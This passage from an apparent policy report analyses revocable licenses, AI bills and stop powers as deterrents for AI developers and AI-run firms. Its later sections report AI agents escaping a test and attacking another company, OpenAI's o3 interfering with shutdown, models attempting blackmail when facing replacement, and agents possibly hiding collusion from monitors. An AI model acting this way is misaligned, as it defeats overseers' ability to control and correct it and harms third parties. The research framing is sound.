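The rules did not become much clearer afterward. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of October, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) described a further agreement between the White House and several technology companies, which was also voluntary and had no formal means of enforcement.

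### Withdrawal for misconduct and withdrawal for danger

An authority may withdraw a permission because the holder did something wrong or because the activity turned out to be dangerous. Withdrawal for either reason can protect the public, but it encourages good conduct only if the holder knows beforehand what counts as good conduct and can make withdrawal less likely by behaving well.

Withdrawing licenses because of dangers that no holder could have prevented weakens the incentive in the same way as mistaken revocation. Suppose a careful holder of the $90 million license has a 30 percent chance each year of losing it this way, while a careless holder has a 50 percent chance of losing it. The license is then worth only about $24 million, and the largest gain from carelessness that it deters falls from $45 million to about $5 million. If careful and careless holders had the same chance of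 losing the license, it would deter no carelessness.

| Case | Main reason the authorities gave | What the company could have known beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | Published rules listed both as grounds for suspension | Indefinite suspension; GM ended the business 14 months later |
| Tesla | Misleading names for driver-assistance features | The DMV's objection from 2023, then an order with a deadline | Tesla dropped "Autopilot" and avoided suspension |
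| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | No published standard for jailbreaks; the two sides dispute what warning officials gave | Access fully halted for two weeks, then restored in stages |
| GPT-5.6 | Security concerns before release | No published standard | Limited release, then clearance for a broad launch |

Tesla could control its advertising, and Cruise could control what it told the DMV. Cruise had less control over whether its cars injured someone, but its engineering and testing affected the odds. A rule against unsafe cars can therefore encourage care even when the authority does not have to prove misconduct, much as the threat of closing insolvent banks can encourage safer lending.

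The action against Anthropic is harder to classify. If Amodei refused a reasonable request to fix a serious flaw, as Sacks's account implies, the government was responding to conduct that Anthropic could control. If officials halted the model because someone had found a minor jailbreak, they were applying a standard that Anthropic believes no developer can meet, since every known safeguard is vulnerable to some jailbreak. Under that standard, spending more on safeguards might delay a halt but could not prevent one.

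A developer could do more to meet a standard based on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could publish the score at which it would halt a model. Companies that sell the models would want that score set high, so a regulator could not simply adopt theirs.

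OpenAI's case involved no accusation of misconduct. The delay may have been sensible if officials needed time to test the model, but it gave OpenAI no reason to be more careful than it had already been. Developers could learn from June 2026 that they should stay on good terms with officials. That may lead them to share more information about dangers, which would be useful, but it may also lead them to satisfy officials on matters unrelated to safety.

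An authority can act against danger without discouraging honesty if it treats the two kinds of withdrawal differently. In the earlier example, a company saved $9 million by hiding an accident. Suppose the authority never revoked a permit over a reported accident, but in 30 percent of cases suspended it for long enough to cost the holder $9 million. Reporting an accident would then cost an expected $2.7 million, while hiding it would still cost $18 million. A more valuable permit would give the company a stronger reason to report. But accidents would cost the holder less, so the authority would need another penalty, such as a fine, for those that better engineering could have prevented.

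## What AI developers could lose under existing and proposed rules

No American law requires a company to get a license before it trains or sells a general-purpose AI model. When the Commerce Department halted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic lost sales for a few weeks, but it had no license for the government to revoke. Some proposals would create such a license. Others would protect careful developers from lawsuits, and most of the recent proposals would let the government order a company to stop using or selling a particular model.

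### Licenses to train and deploy

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to take the licenses away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress did not adopt one. A 2025 bill proposed something close to licensing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would ban companies from deploying the largest models unless they took part in a federal evaluation program and handed over code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

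In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building AI more capable than humans, proposes an independent federal agency that would issue three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and would have to show how it would manage the risks and shut the model down. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application license for their declared purpose. Cloud companies and data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers.

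The compute license would help enforce the training license. A data center just below the threshold would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. A developer that had lost its training license would therefore struggle to train a new frontier model at any unlicensed site in the United States, although it could move abroad.

Under ControlAI's proposal, a board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models. But ControlAI does not explain on what grounds or how quickly the agency could revoke a license, so a developer could not judge how its conduct would affect its chances of keeping one.

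The plan does not limit the number of licenses, so a license would be valuable mainly because qualifying would be difficult and expensive, which would keep some competitors out. But the plan would also ban some of the most profitable products a developer could sell, including any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Suppose a license would otherwise let its holder earn an extra $5 billion a year, and $3 billion of that depends on products the agency bans. With d = 0.9, the ban cuts the license's value from $45 billion to $18 billion. Similarly, González found that limits on what banks could do seemed to lower their charter values.

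Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the government to approve individual models. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which he compares frontier models to airplanes. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model, and the government would block or reverse its release if it failed. A developer could sell its approved model while a competitor could not sell a rejected one. But approval of a single model is worth money only until a better model replaces it, while a license for the whole company also covers its future models.

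### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. Developers without a certificate could keep selling their models, but without this protection.

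Ball's proposal partly avoids Svorny's objection that certification gives its holder no lasting profit to lose, because certified developers would get a legal benefit that uncertified competitors lack. Suppose a developer expects to spend $200 million a year on misuse claims, and certification costs it $50 million a year but removes the claims. The certificate is then worth $1.35 billion. If misconduct led to its withdrawal half the time, the expected loss would be $675 million, which would deter misconduct that gained the developer less than that.

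The protection is worth the most to the developer whose customers do the most harm. If a careless developer expected claims of $600 million a year, the same certificate would be worth nearly $5 billion to it. Underpriced deposit insurance has the same flaw, since it is worth most to a bank that takes large risks. The developer has a strong reason to keep the certificate. But because it no longer pays for the harm, it has a reason to prevent misuse only if the certifying body would notice its carelessness.

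California considered rewarding developers in this way but did not. An early version of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private organizations certify AI models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes how certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

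A good audit could still help a developer in court. If it cut the chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit from 40 percent to 30 percent, it would save the developer an expected $50 million. But the law does not require developers to have an audit, and Sen. McNerney's office calls the system voluntary. The law also gives developers no certificate that the state could withdraw.

The state can withdraw its approval of the auditors. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, and procedures for suspending or ending that designation. The grounds the agency must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

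### Revocable licenses for auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors much more to lose. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would require developers to hire a federally licensed verifier if, over three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would assess their safety measures and report at least every six months.

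A licensed verifier would have customers who were legally required to hire a licensed firm, and it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. An unlicensed auditor would have neither advantage, so the license could be valuable. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if the verifier had misled the government, lost its independence, or approved models that were too risky. In the last case, the verifier could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

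This gives a verifier a good reason to report bad news, but the developer may have more at stake than the verifier. If the license is worth $90 million and the chance of losing it for a lenient report is 50 percent, the threat deters a verifier from accepting favors worth up to $45 million. A developer that would lose $25 million in profit for every day it delayed a model could afford to offer more than that to avoid a two-day delay. A bribe would be illegal and risky, but a developer can also reward leniency by renewing a verifier's contract. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on an audit's results, but a developer could still hire a different verifier the next year.

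A verifier could also have its license revoked if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. This would protect the public from useless audits, but it would not encourage care if a careful verifier could do little to avoid losing its license this way. The department may be reluctant to revoke a license if only three or four firms can do the work, as prosecutors were reluctant to lose another large accounting firm after Arthur Andersen. The bill addresses this only by having a congressional watchdog report each year on the number of verifiers and whether they can meet demand.

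### Powers to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An order could cover training and the developer's own use of the model as well as sales, and would have to state the conditions for lifting the restrictions or suspension.

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would apply to developers that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power.

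Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The department could ask only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill is narrower than the rule in Amodei's essay, which would require a model to meet high safety standards before anyone could use it.

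The EU AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission gained this power in August 2026.

| Rule | Who can stop a model | Ground | Speed and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Immediately in an emergency; up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days |
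| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | As soon as practicable; an appeal does not pause the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | When the judge rules |
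| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole | No fixed deadline; the Commission may first negotiate with the developer |

Baker Botts notes that recently disclosed AI incidents have not caused damage on the scale in Anthropic's draft. A court might still be able to use the power, because the draft refers to a foreseeable risk and does not require the harm to have happened. The AI Kill Switch Act does require an actual incident, but it defines some incidents very broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions.

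The definition might also miss serious cases, because the bill excludes events during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu introduced the bill days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. If the bill had been law, OpenAI could have argued that the attack was part of a test, and the government could have replied that the test ended when the models escaped.

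The American bills have not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

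### Why a stop power creates no rent

None of these four rules requires a developer to get permission to sell a model. A company that complies perfectly does not gain customers, higher prices or legal protection that a careless competitor lacks, so the rules create no rent for a developer to protect. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register, with a fine of $10,000 for each day they fail to, but registering only involves filing a form and paying a fee. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from requiring a developer to get approval for a model because of catastrophic risks, so states could not create a license of this kind.

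A stop order can still threaten profits that come from somewhere else, as the suspension of Cruise's permits did. An AI developer can profit from loyal customers or from having a better model than its competitors, and an order that halts its sales takes that profit away. If competition has already eliminated the profit, the developer loses very little from the order. Similarly, in Suarez's banking model, the threat of closure has no effect on a bank with no market power.

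The developer may also need future sales to recover money it has already spent. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and then earns $150 million a month above its running costs until competitors match it after seven months. It earns $1.05 billion in total, barely more than it cost to train. A permanent government halt on the day of release would cost the developer all $1.05 billion, while a halt after six months would cost it only $150 million. The threat of a halt therefore gives the developer a strong reason to test the model before release but a much weaker one to keep monitoring it later.

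### How large the penalties are

The AI Kill Switch Act has the largest fine in the American bills, at $20 million for each day a company defies an order. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The fine is 11 percent of that daily revenue, but a company deciding whether to obey would compare the fine with the profit on the sales it would have to stop, not with its total revenue.

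In deciding whether to obey an order, a company would compare the fine with the profit it would lose, which is revenue minus the cost of running the model. Training costs don't count because the company has already paid them. Suppose running costs are half of revenue. If an order covered all of Anthropic's models, the company would lose $89 million a day in profit by obeying, more than four times the fine. If the order covered models that brought in a fifth of revenue, it would lose $17.8 million a day, slightly less than the fine. A fixed fine can therefore exceed the profit lost by obeying an order against one product but be far smaller than the profit lost when an order covers the whole company.

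The EU's maximum fine for ignoring the European Commission is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.95 billion, which is what the American bill would charge for about 98 days of defiance.

Developers are unlikely to openly defy a halt order under the FRONTIER Act. The maximum fine is only $10 million a day, but anyone who deliberately violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind companies that knowingly helped the developer violate it, possibly including the cloud company running the model. For a developer that expects to obey, the main penalty is the sales it would lose during the halt.

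That loss may be too small to deter a developer from taking risks. Suppose a developer can release a model 30 days early by skipping safety tests, and each day of sales brings the same profit, so it gains 30 days of profit. The table shows how likely punishment must be to outweigh that gain. For comparison, the last two rows assume the developer has a license that the government could revoke, again with d = 0.9.

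| What the developer would lose | Loss in days of profit | Chance of punishment needed to deter early release |
|---|---|---|
| Sales during a 45-day order | 45 | 67% |
| Sales during a 45-day order and one 90-day order | 135 | 22% |
| A license that would be profitable for one more year | 329 | 9% |
| A license that would be profitable indefinitely | 3,285 | 0.9% |

The size of the company makes no difference here, because a larger developer gains more from an early release but also loses more from a halt. How customers respond does matter. If many of them left for good during a 45-day halt, the developer would lose much more than 45 days of profit. If they switched to its older models, it would lose less. In general, though, a short halt deters violations only if the government catches most of them, whereas the threat of losing a lasting license could deter them even if it caught few.

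Developers can also lower the chance of punishment by hiding what happened. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to report an incident within 15 days, and the report could lead to a shutdown. A developer that stayed silent for 100 days past the deadline would risk a fine of at most $200 million, which is little more than Anthropic's reported revenue for one day. As in the example of the hidden accident, the temptation to stay silent grows with the cost of a shutdown.

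### Whether the license value would last

A license is valuable only if customers cannot easily buy something similar from a company without one. American banks faced such competition when money market funds offered savers a close substitute for bank deposits. For AI developers, the substitutes are foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Ball expects any AI ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year.

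A developer that keeps releasing better models can stay ahead, so a three-month lag does not make its license worthless after three months. The license's value depends on how much customers will pay to be a few months ahead. Suppose a license would bring in an extra $10 billion a year in profit if customers had no alternative, making it worth $90 billion. If half of that profit disappeared because customers could use a seven-month-old model, the license would be worth $45 billion. If three-quarters disappeared because the alternative was only three months old, it would be worth $22.5 billion.

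Anthropic's reported revenue suggests that many customers pay for the newest models even though cheaper ones follow closely. But revenue does not show how much profit would remain after the cost of training each new model. Average lags may also hide large differences between tasks. A company that uses AI to summarize documents may be happy with last year's model, while one that uses it to find weaknesses in its own software may need the best.

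Falling license values could make developers more reckless, as falling charter values may have done to banks in the 1980s. A regulator might still assume that a license encouraged caution after it had lost most of its value. The regulator could try to preserve that value by restricting foreign and open-weight models, but customers would then pay more and researchers would lose tools they rely on. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce against people who had already downloaded a model.

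Revoking an open-weight developer's license would not recall copies of its models that other people already have. The developer could still lose the right to train or release its next model. Whether that would be a serious loss depends on how the developer makes money from models it gives away.

### Objections to licensing AI developers

Critics object that licensing protects established companies from competition. A license that works by restricting entry does this by design. The bills try to spare small companies by covering only the largest developers, but as Ball points out, a fixed threshold that only frontier models reach today will soon cover many ordinary ones. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds to prevent this. But exempting more companies from a licensing law leaves its license holders with more unlicensed competitors.

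The government could capture some of the license's value by charging for it, as Becker and Stigler suggested for officials' jobs. If it sold a license worth $10 billion for $8 billion, the holder would gain only $2 billion but still have $10 billion to lose. But the fee would tempt the government to revoke and resell licenses, and it would keep out safe new companies without much money.

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency that regulates it. One reason for concern is that Anthropic wrote its own bill, under which the government could stop a model only by persuading a judge. Another is that ControlAI suggests paying for its proposed agency with fees from the companies it would regulate, which would secure the agency's budget but could make it reluctant to put a major contributor out of business.

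ControlAI tries to limit political influence by having commissioners from both parties serve staggered terms. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and proposes several competing private bodies. Competition might improve the tests, but the bodies could also attract developers by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the FRONTIER Act addresses it by revoking the licenses of verifiers whose judgments turn out to be wrong, which makes the regulator's own willingness to act even more important.

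The Constitution may also limit what an American licensing agency could do. The Supreme Court has held that the government generally cannot take away a license someone needs to earn a living without a fair hearing, although officials can act first in an emergency if a hearing follows promptly. In a 1965 free speech case, the Court ruled that a state film censorship board could block a film only briefly before going to court to justify the ban. Courts have not settled how far this rule would protect an AI model, which can produce speech but can also carry out a cyberattack.

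Anthropic's draft would fit the 1965 ruling best, because a judge would decide before the model was halted. If the developer asked for a hearing, the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to justify its order at one within about a month. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the first order, which might last 45 days, or half the lead of a developer three months ahead of its competitors.

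### What a stronger design would need

If the authorities punished one violation in ten, only the threat of losing more than 300 days of profit would deter a developer from releasing a model 30 days early. None of the American bills would reliably expose a developer to a loss that large, although the government could impose one by renewing a stop order several times. A revocable license could reliably create that risk if it came with lasting benefits, such as the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes or access to customers allowed to buy only from licensed developers.

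Developers would also have to know what could make them lose the license. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and honest experts could disagree widely about that. A published test with a passing score would give developers a clearer target, though some might prepare only for the test. The agency would need to change the tests regularly and give developers time to meet new standards.

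The bill's ordinary fines, at most $1 million a day for each violation, are also much less severe than an order to stop using a model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and sponsored SB 813, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. A regulator could first bar a developer from taking on new customers, then from training its next model, and revoke its license only if it still failed to fix the problem. The first two steps resemble the limits on growth that regulators imposed on Wells Fargo and TD Bank, and would let existing customers keep using the models they depend on.

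The threat to revoke a large developer's license would be believable only if customers such as hospitals and banks had an alternative. The AI Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require developers to be able to move important operations to a backup system or an earlier version of a model. However, an earlier version might share the fault, and it would not help if the developer had lost its license. Hospitals and banks could instead arrange in advance to switch to another company's model.

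Competitors reduce the value of a developer's license, but they also make it easier to revoke because customers can switch to them. Suppose the government can prove half of all violations. If a license is worth $90 billion but customers have no alternative, the government would revoke it in only one proven case in 50. The threat of revocation then deters violations that would gain the developer up to $0.9 billion. If close substitutes halve the license's value but make the government willing to revoke it in one proven case in four, the threat deters violations that would gain the developer up to about $5.6 billion.

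## Whether an AI-run firm would act to keep its license

Revoking a company's license hurts its owners. In an AI-run firm, where AI systems make most operating decisions, the owners may have little influence over how the firm behaves.

A license can deter misconduct by an AI-run firm even if the AI places no value on it, provided the owners would bear the loss and can change or replace the AI. Suppose an AI finds an illegal way to earn $20 million for the holder of the $90 million license in the original example. The owners still stand to lose an expected $45 million, so they have good reason to choose a careful system and replace it if it misbehaves.

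If the owners can't tell what the AI is doing, they can't act on their reason to protect the license. The license then deters misconduct only if the AI's own objective includes the profit the firm would lose without it.

### Why owners may not control the AI

Bank shareholders face a milder version of this problem, because managers choose the loans. In the earlier example of the bank with a $36 charter, gambling gains the owners $4.50 on average but costs them an expected $5.40 in charter value. A manager who gets a tenth of this year's profit as a bonus and retires next year would gain $0.45 on average from gambling and lose nothing. If the manager had to hold a tenth of the bank's shares for many years, gambling would also cost the manager an expected $0.54, so the manager would want safe loans too. Some managers are more cautious than shareholders would like, because they have a good salary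 to lose and get no share of the profit if a gamble succeeds.

Owners can't pay an AI in shares, so they have to influence its objective. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that they can do this only partly. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions to reach a goal, gets its goals from its training data, the rewards it received in training, its developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and these can conflict. An owner who tells the agent to protect the license adds one more influence.

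Arbel and colleagues imagine that a Walmart employee commits murder and the law can punish only Walmart. The company should pay if it encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but often only the employee knew about it in advance. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must also give AI agents something to lose. For a penalty to work, it has to make the agent's goal harder to reach and the agent has to change its plans in response, but the agent does not have to be conscious.

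Owners can also choose not to use an AI they can't supervise, an option the comparison leaves out. The threat of losing a valuable license could persuade them to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions. The threat works best when owners have a lot at stake. An owner who puts $50,000 into an AI-run company with limited liability can lose only that money and the value of any license the company holds.

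### When an AI's objective counts the lost profit

Almost any long-term goal requires money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect an AI that runs a company to protect the company's assets, even if it gives no weight to the law itself. A license would be one of those assets.

In the condition for compliance, g ≤ pV, V then has to be the future profit that the AI's objective includes, which can be much less than the license is worth to the owners. If the AI's objective is to maximize this quarter's profit, V is close to zero. The table uses the earlier example of a license that earns $10 million a year, with d = 0.9 and a 50% chance that misconduct leads to revocation.

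| The AI's situation | Loss from revocation that its objective counts | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| It will run the firm indefinitely | $90 million | $45 million |
| Each year a newer model has a 50% chance of replacing it, and its objective ignores what happens afterward | $8.2 million | $4.1 million |
| A newer model will replace it, but its objective counts the firm's profit whoever runs the firm | $90 million | $45 million |
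| Its task ends after one more year | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| After revocation, a copy can run a new company that earns 90% as much, and its objective counts that profit | $9 million | $4.5 million |

Developers often release new models within months, so an AI is much less likely than a human manager to be in the same job five years from now. Early replacement weakens its reason to protect the license only if its objective is to earn the profit itself. If its objective is for the profit to be earned, no matter who earns it, the AI has no reason to disregard the years after its replacement. But it then also loses little when the authority closes one company, as long as a copy can earn the profit through another.

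A license therefore has the strongest effect on an AI whose objective is the long-term profit of one particular firm, no matter who runs the firm. Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly that objective and confirm that this worked.

Regulators or developers could also build the penalty into the AI's training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests reducing a learning agent's reward when it appears to collude, restricting what it can do, or excluding it from transactions. A penalty in training does not depend on the agent foreseeing a loss years ahead. But it punishes only misconduct that the trainers detect, so the agent may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

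### Licenses for individual AI agents

A financial adviser who loses one license may be able to continue under another, but an AI could return as a copy, as a slightly altered model or through a new company. The authority also has to find out which AI was responsible. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

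AI agents have no equivalent of people's birth records and identity numbers, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would tie each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Other businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. If an owner lost permission for one agent and registered another under a new name, the registry would reveal the connection. It would not reach agents whose users never register them, a limit the paper acknowledges, and an owner could ask someone else to register the replacement. The paper also says evidence is still needed that the registry works in practice.

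Arbel and colleagues propose registering a company, which they call an A-corp, instead of each AI agent. Identified people would own the company, and AI systems would run it. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate that only the company could issue. The AI in charge could give its assistants narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the certificate as the company's act, so a court would not have to decide whether 17 copies of a model were one agent or 17. Revoking the company's license would affect all the copies at once.

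An AI could still respond to revocation by setting up a new A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage an AI from creating many of them. But if a new company costs $1 million to set up and can take over the old one's business immediately, revocation costs the AI only $1 million and deters gains of up to $500,000. To prevent this, the authority would have to refuse a new license to the same owners and to any company using the same AI.

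Arbel and colleagues also predict that A-corps with poor internal controls will waste their money and fail, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and respond to the law. But competition could equally favor companies that profit from undetected misconduct. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that the law should ban companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. Such companies might move to the country with the weakest rules, but Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of selling to American customers or renting computing power.

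A third kind of license would cover a particular use of an AI. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates for a specific combination of model, data, human oversight, shutdown controls and purpose. The system would have to pass on each of five scores, so one that performed very well but was hard to shut down would fail. The certificate would expire, and the authority could revoke it after a serious incident. Hospitals and insurers could check its status automatically, which would make it hard to move a rejected system from one hospital to another, but the authority would still have to recognize the system after someone had changed it slightly. The proposal is a blueprint, and its deterrent effect would depend on how many customers refused to use a system without a certificate.

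Hardware licenses would address copying more directly, because every copy needs a computer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that work only with a valid digital license. Each license would allow a fixed amount of computation, measured by a meter on the chip. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its operator got another license. The authority could end a firm's operations by doing nothing, as Victoria's regulator could have done with Crown's casino.

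O'Gara and colleagues explain how to prevent some simple kinds of cheating. The issuer would sign each license so that nobody could forge one, number it so that a chip would reject an old one, and tie it to a single chip. Intel already sells licenses that unlock features on some of its chips. It is less certain that the meter and the chip's memory could withstand determined tampering by the owner, or that the system could work across hundreds of thousands of chips. The license also controls the chip, not the AI, so a banned AI could keep running on someone else's licensed chip or on an older chip without a meter. A regulator would probably also need a registry to know whose computing to cut off.

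### How AI agents respond to penalties

The best evidence comes from simulated firms. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents ran competing firms that each sold the same two products. Every round, the agents decided how much of each product to make. Firms in this position can collude by dividing the market, so that each sells mostly one product and faces little competition.

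Some pairs played without any rules against collusion, and others received a written ban. In a third group, a computer program checked for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit. As a last resort, it suspended a firm from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

| Treatment (90 runs each) | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Average total profit |
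|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | $76,711 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.82 | $66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six combinations of models, which came from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties around a condition much like g ≤ pV, with the expected cost of fines and suspensions in place of V. The results suggest that AI agents told to maximize profit can respond to a penalty even when they ignore a rule that carries no penalty.

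These results provide much less evidence about licenses, because the program issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and a suspended firm always came back. The agents also received a message every round about their status and how to recover it, so some may have followed the advice without weighing the penalty. The program checked for some of the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, so agents could have improved their scores by colluding less visibly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cautions that market experiments of this kind are small and heavily restricted, often with only two agents.

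Other agents responded less sensibly to penalties. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had AI agents choose which posts to publish and earn points called karma. Posts in one category, Tier 5, risked removal. When the chance of removal rose from 30 to 50 percent, the agents chose Tier 5 posts at least as often as before, even though these posts now earned an average of 504 karma, compared with 3,076 for other choices. An agent trying only to earn karma would have avoided them.

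The researchers also told some agents that they would be eliminated if they missed a target of 50,000 karma. This raised the share of Tier 5 choices by 9.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 17.3. Neither a higher target without elimination nor threatening language had a clear effect. The agents faced elimination for poor results, not for misconduct, much like a weak bank that gambles to save its charter. A license that an AI-run firm would lose for missing a financial target could therefore encourage the misconduct the regulator wants to prevent.

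A job offer can tempt a human auditor to overlook a problem, but it may not tempt an AI. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents reviewed company accounts while a finance chief hinted at future employment or a partner in the audit firm hinted at promotion. The hints never made the agents more likely to give in. Most of the commercial models recognized the finance chief's hint as a threat to their independence and reported it to someone more senior. The hints also contained praise, which may have made the agents firmer. If AI agents don't care about having a career, they are harder to bribe with one, but the threat of ending it would not deter them from misconduct either.

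In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model simulated people in several countries, and the simulated people committed fewer crimes as the stated punishment became more severe. The model was predicting how people would behave, so the result does not show that the threat of punishment would affect the model's own conduct.

There is less evidence from real businesses. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly because it sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked for them. Claude had no license to lose, but the trial showed that an AI told to make a profit may not reliably protect even the current month's earnings.

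None of these experiments tested whether an AI-run firm would behave better to avoid permanently losing a valuable license. A direct test would hold constant the gain from misconduct and the chance of detection, and vary only how many profitable rounds the firm would lose. If the theory applies to AI, agents with more to lose should break the rules less often. Researchers could then tell some agents that a newer model was about to replace them, or that they could start again under a new name.

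### Models facing shutdown or replacement

Some models act to prevent their own shutdown. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when instructed to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again.

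Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models give weight to the survival of their copies. If so, revocation might matter less to an AI that has a copy elsewhere. But small changes in wording can affect a model's answers for many reasons, and a model trained to finish tasks may resist shutdown mainly because it would interrupt the task.

In other simulations, researchers created a conflict between a model's goals and its user's plans, and some models attempted blackmail. These results suggest that a threat of replacement can change a model's behavior, but they don't show that it improves it. The models faced a decision that someone had already made, and some tried to overturn it. The simulations didn't give them a choice between honest and dishonest work before the threat.

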